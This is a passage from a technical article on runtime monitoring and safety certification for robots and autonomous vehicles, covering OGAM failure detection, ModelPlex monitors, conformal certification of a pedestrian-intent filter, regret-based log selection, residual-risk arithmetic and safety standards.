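| π0.5 | 11 of 11 (100%) | 5 of 119 (4.2%) | 5.0 s |

In most of the 12 failures that OGAM did not detect, the robot attended to the right object but physically missed it. Its attention looked normal, so a lower threshold would be a poor fix. A sensor that checks whether the gripper is holding anything might catch some of these failures.

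The detection rates apply to failures caused by rewording, with every object in its usual place. They don't show how OGAM would respond to a moved object or a person reaching into the scene. Darwish and colleagues tested OGAM only in simulation and do not claim a guaranteed limit on false stops. A stricter calibration method, which used separate runs for different parts of the calculation, reduced detection to 76% for OpenVLA-OFT and 84% for UniVLA. OGAM also cannot stop the robot until 5 s into a run, which is too late for many hazards to people.

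The comparison with other monitors shows that a monitor's result in one test may not hold in another. Plan consistency, one of Sentinel's two signals, detected nine of π0.5's 11 failures (82%) in this test, but Bhardwaj and colleagues had found it no better than chance on the same policy with different tasks. Eleven failures is a small sample, but the contrast is a good reason to retest a monitor whenever the policy or the tasks change.

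OGAM had no successful runs to use as references for the 87 new instructions. Darwish and colleagues suggest storing combinations that proved unreliable in testing, so the software can warn a user who requests one. The list would cover only the combinations tested, but it would need no new failure detector.

### ModelPlex: checking that a proof still applies

Unlike a test, formal verification can prove that every run of a mathematical model is safe. The proof applies to a real robot only while the robot and its surroundings behave as the model allows. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) presents a method for checking this during operation.

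Their example is a water tank whose level $x$ must not exceed a maximum $m$. A controller chooses the flow $f$ into or out of the tank, up to 1 litre per second either way, and runs at least once every $\varepsilon$ seconds. The tank cannot overflow before the next decision if

$$-1 \le f \le \frac{m-x}{\varepsilon}$$

If the tank holds 9 litres, its maximum is 10 litres and the controller runs every 2 s, the inflow can be at most 0.5 litres per second. ModelPlex produces three monitors:

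- The controller monitor checks each command. It would reject an inflow of 0.8 litres per second and use a safe default instead.
- The model monitor compares the result with the model. After 2 s at 0.3 litres per second, the level should be 9.6 litres. A reading of 9.9 would show that the proof no longer describes the tank, unless measurement error could explain the difference.
- The prediction monitor allows for a limited error in advance. If the real inflow could exceed the command by 0.1 litres per second, it would permit only 0.4.

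A simpler monitor that checked whether the level was below 10 litres would raise an alarm only after the tank had overflowed. ModelPlex uses a theorem prover to derive the earlier checks from the verified model. The prover does the difficult calculations offline, so the monitor only has to insert measured values into an arithmetic formula.

At the kerb, the car's model might use a minimum braking rate of 5 m/s². During 0.1 s of full braking, the speed should then fall by at least 0.5 m/s. If it falls by only 0.3 m/s, the model monitor can detect that the assumed minimum is wrong, but the car may already be too close to the pedestrian. A prediction monitor that allowed for a wet road from the start would trigger braking in time, but on a dry road it would do so earlier than necessary.

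Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that no monitor can guarantee safety if there is no limit on how much reality can differ from the model. They also treat frequent alarms from the model monitor as a sign that engineers should revise the model.

#### Assumptions about people

The same approach can check a simple human model. Aniculaesei, Arnsberger and colleagues (2016), in *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments*, verified a simulated service robot that had to stop before a moving obstacle reached it. The proof depended on the obstacle's maximum speed. In their example, the robot assumes this is 0.2, but it is 0.15 in the design model and 0.25 in use. The runtime monitor detects the discrepancy and brings the robot to a safe state.

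The check may come too late if the obstacle is already close when it first exceeds the assumed speed. Suppose a robot takes 2 s to stop and its controller is designed for people walking at up to 1.6 m/s. Someone moving at 2 m/s covers 0.8 m more in that time than the design allows for, so the safety margin must include at least that distance. The monitor can then stop the robot in time and record that the assumed speed was too low.

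#### Using the same check before and after release

In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) applied ModelPlex to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the rule for safe distances on the road. They proved that a car following another in the same lane would not collide with it under the rule's assumptions. Their monitors measure how close a simulated test comes to breaking the model's conditions, so a test and a runtime check can use the same definition of safe behaviour.

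Before engineers complete a proof, they can compile the model into a program and test it. A collision in simulation may reveal a mistake in the model, which they can correct before trying the proof again. The completed proof also covers the compiled controller, as long as the car's real movement fits the model.

Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, extended this chain of proof to executable software, where a programming error could otherwise undermine a correct proof, and evaluated it on ordinary robot hardware. *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (2019) uses the same tools with maximum braking as the fallback. Its proof covers how the robot follows a series of target points, but another part of the system must choose safe points. If that part places a target where a person is standing, the robot can hit them while following the verified rule.

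### Certifying a filter that infers intent

A safety filter that relies on a neural network is harder to prove correct, but engineers can test it extensively before use. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) studied a filter that uses the positions of a car and a person, along with the car's beliefs about that person, so it can account for what the car is likely to learn during the encounter.

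In the simulation, the person crossing the road is either a pedestrian or someone riding a Segway. The filter assumes a top speed along the road of 2 m/s for a pedestrian and 8 m/s for a rider, and it ignores either possibility when its probability falls below 20%. If the estimated probability of a pedestrian is 85%, the filter ignores the rider possibility, and the area it calculates the person could reach in the next second becomes much smaller.

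In 1,000 trials, a simulated person used movements learned to defeat the car. With this filter, the car stayed safe in 94.3% of trials and completed its task in 99.8%. With a filter that considered only physical positions and speeds, it stayed safe in 77.7% and completed its task in 37.6%. Both filters were neural-network approximations, so the result doesn't show that an exact worst-case calculation would be less safe.

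The simulated person learned to exploit a weakness in the new filter. The person moved ambiguously, which kept the car from identifying them in time. If the car rules out the correct possibility, the person can also move in a way that the filter no longer accounts for.

#### How the certification works

Hu's certification uses conformal prediction to turn a large set of simulated encounters into a limit on the failure rate. It draws $N$ random starting situations from those the filter considers safe, simulates each encounter and counts $k$ failures. It then finds a failure rate $\epsilon$ for which

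$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}\epsilon^i(1-\epsilon)^{N-i} \le \beta$$

The left side is the probability of seeing at most $k$ failures if the true failure rate is $\epsilon$. With no failures, it becomes $(1-\epsilon)^N$, the expression used to derive the rule of three. Hu set $\beta$ to 1 in 100,000, which is much stricter than the usual 5%.

In 20,000 encounters lasting up to 10 s, the standard method found 438 failures and certified a safety rate of at least 97.34%. The car's inference about the person was wrong in 475 encounters, and 338 of those were unsafe. The other 19,525 encounters contained only 100 failures:

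| Inference about the person | Encounters | Unsafe | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 475 | 338 | 71% |
| Correct | 19,525 | 100 | 0.5% |

Hu separates errors of inference from errors of the filter. The standard method can raise the certified rate by accepting only starting situations with a larger safety margin, but it applies that margin everywhere, including where the car's inference is reliable. The stricter margin raised the certified rate to 98.7%, but the car could use the filter in fewer situations.

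Hu instead trained a classifier on a million simulated starting situations to predict whether the inference would stay correct. The certification then covered only situations where the classifier predicted that it would. Another 20,000 encounters produced 107 failures, and the certified safety rate rose to 99.21%. The inference was wrong in 101 of those failures, so most of the remaining risk came from cases the classifier had failed to exclude.

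The two certified rates cover different situations. The classifier rejected 4.67% of situations in a separate test, and in those the car would need a fallback, such as a more cautious filter or a human driver. Assuming the two samples are comparable, the overall failure limit is lower than the standard method's only if the fallback fails in less than about 41% of the rejected cases. A good fallback should achieve this, but a driver who has to take over suddenly may not.

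#### What the certificate covers

The 99.21% applies to encounters like the simulated ones, in which the person follows the same adversarial strategy. Hu expects no more failures with less aggressive people, but the certificate doesn't prove this. The certificate also assumes that the filter's interventions don't change the statistics of how encounters unfold. This assumption could fail at the kerb, where a pedestrian may start to cross because the filter has made the car brake.

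The certified failure limit of 0.79% per encounter would be far too high for ordinary traffic, but it isn't an estimate of the collision rate on the road, because most pedestrians don't try to deceive a car into hitting them. It is more useful for comparing filters and finding where their errors come from. Hu proposes using the results to improve both the filter and the inference. Certifying the revised version would then require new simulations.

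### Choosing useful encounters from deployment logs

Deployment logs can supply more realistic encounters, but most will contain nothing useful for improving the controller. Regret, the hindsight measure of Nakamura and colleagues, can pick out the useful ones. In its usual form, it is the difference in reward between the best available action and the robot's own:

$$\text{regret} = \max_{a} R(a) - R(\hat a)$$

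Here $\hat a$ is the robot's actual action, and $R$ is calculated from what the other people or vehicles really did. However, the same difference in reward can mean different things in different scenes. The collision with the stranded truck had a regret of 11.4, and a scene in which the robot swerved aggressively around nearby traffic at a junction had almost the same regret, 11.7.

Nakamura and colleagues therefore convert the rewards into probabilities before comparing them:

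$$P(a) = \frac{e^{R(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{R(a')}}, \qquad \text{generalised regret} = \max_a P(a) - P(\hat a)$$

With the new measure, the collision with the truck scores 0.56 and the swerve 0.34. The measure also works for planners that assign probabilities to actions without calculating rewards. In the tests with a small wheeled robot, the collision scored 0.307, while the two harmless runs scored 0.078 and 0.053.

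The conversion has a drawback when several actions are equally good. Suppose the car held its speed and earned a reward of 0, when braking would have earned 5. If those were the only two options, the generalised regret would be 0.99. If slowing down and moving over would each have earned 5 as well, the regret would be 0.33, although holding speed was just as bad. The score therefore depends partly on which alternatives the planner considers.

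#### Results from 96 driving scenes

Nakamura and colleagues tested the measure on 96 simulated driving scenes, each lasting 20 s, and selected the 20 with the highest regret. Only 35% of these scenes were also among the 20 with the largest forecast errors. The selections from the two versions of regret overlapped by 95%, so converting to probabilities made little difference in this test.

Nakamura and colleagues also tried Farid and colleagues' cost-based check, which flagged every scene. The predictor had learned from recorded traffic, and the simulated vehicles behaved differently. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that this made the predicted costs too inaccurate for a useful comparison. Regret avoids this problem because it doesn't use the predicted costs.

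To test whether high-regret scenes were useful for training, they set aside 20 scenes and retrained the predictor on different selections from the other 76. They then ran the car again in the scenes they had set aside. A lower collision cost is better:

| Scenes used for retraining | Collision cost in 3 high-regret scenes | Collision cost in 17 low-regret scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.83 | 0.41 |
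| 20 with the lowest regret | 7.49 | 0.67 |
| 20 chosen at random | 7.21 | 0.50 |
| 20 with the highest regret | 3.76 | 0.40 |
| All 76 | 1.18 | 0.49 |

Retraining on the 20 high-regret scenes reduced the collision cost in difficult scenes by 65%, compared with 33% for 20 random scenes. Nakamura and colleagues describe the high-regret scenes as 23% of the data, although 20 of 76 is 26%. Retraining on all 76 scenes reduced the collision cost by 89%, so choosing by regret is most useful when a team cannot train on every scene. The final test included only three high-regret scenes, too few to show how large the benefit would be elsewhere.

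#### From one recorded encounter to many tests

Engineers can also build a stress test from a high-regret encounter. If a pedestrian unexpectedly stepped out at 14 m, they can simulate the same kerb with the pedestrian stepping out slightly earlier, later or faster. The simulated pedestrian should be able to react to the car. Engineers need to keep some of these variations out of the training data to check that any improvement in the controller extends beyond the original encounter.

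Monitor alarms can also point engineers to encounters worth testing. When a safety filter overrides a command, the log shows a safe outcome, so engineers may miss the controller's mistake. If the robot also records the rejected command, they can simulate what would have happened without the intervention. They can then fix the controller if the command was dangerous, or adjust the filter if the command was harmless.

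*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar cycle for satellites. Engineers test the controller in simulation, then on the flight processor, with real components and on robots that imitate a satellite's movement. In orbit, runtime safeguards monitor the controller's performance and enforce hard limits, and engineers use the flight results to improve the simulations. The safeguards also address what Hobbs and colleagues call a trust gap, in which operators don't trust a controller enough to let it gain the experience that could justify trust.

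### How much risk remains

After testing and repairs, suppose the controller would fail in 1 of every 10,000 encounters without a monitor. If the monitor misses 10% of those failures, and the fallback always works after an alarm, the combined failure rate is

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 0.10 = \frac{1}{100{,}000}$$

The 10% must apply to the failures that remain after testing. If the team measured it on failures that engineers have since fixed, the real miss rate may be higher. The following example shows what can happen in 100,000 encounters when testing removes the failures that are easiest for the monitor to catch:

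| Kind of failure | Before repairs | Missed by monitor | After repairs | Missed by monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in clear view | 90 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Pedestrian behind a van | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 10 (10%) | 10 | 5 (50%) |

The monitor performs as before on each kind of failure, but its overall miss rate rises from 10% to 50%. The combined failure rate is now 5 in 100,000. A team that kept using the old miss rate would underestimate the risk by a factor of five.

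The fallback can fail as well. If the monitor misses a share $m$ of failures and the fallback is unsuccessful after a share $b$ of correct alarms, the combined rate is

$$p \times \left[m + (1-m)b\right]$$

With $p = 1/10{,}000$ and both $m$ and $b$ at 10%, the result is 1.9 in 100,000, almost twice the original estimate. Unnecessary interventions can add to this, for example if the robot stops suddenly after a false alarm and another car hits it from behind.

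Engineers can measure the combined risk more reliably by testing the repaired controller, monitor and fallback together. A guided search should look for encounters that end in harm despite the monitor, because controller failures that the fallback keeps from causing harm no longer reveal the main weakness. To estimate the monitor's miss rate, the team needs a fresh, representative sample of the controller's remaining failures. The monitor would have to catch all 29 failures in a sample of 29 to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than about 10%. If the controller fails in one encounter in 10,000, random simulation would need about 290,000 encounters to produce 29 failures.

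### What official assessments ask for

The UN's guidelines for validating automated driving systems combine an audit of the manufacturer's safety processes with simulation, track tests, tests on public roads and reports from vehicles in service. The reports correspond to fleet monitoring.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots and their workcells, requires a risk assessment and verification of the protective measures. If a robot relies on speed and separation monitoring to protect people, engineers have to establish how reliably the sensors, control system and stopping function work as a whole, including their response time. A monitor such as OGAM might reduce spills and failed tasks, but it missed about one failure in ten and would be a poor choice for protecting people.

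UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. It doesn't prescribe one test or pass mark for every product. A developer could support claims about the controller with stress tests, and claims about the monitor with its measured miss rates and response times.

Under UL 4600, developers should also track whether the safety case remains valid during use. If the fleet's logs showed that pedestrians were stepping out late more often, the developer would have to repeat the affected tests and reconsider how fast the car approaches a kerb.
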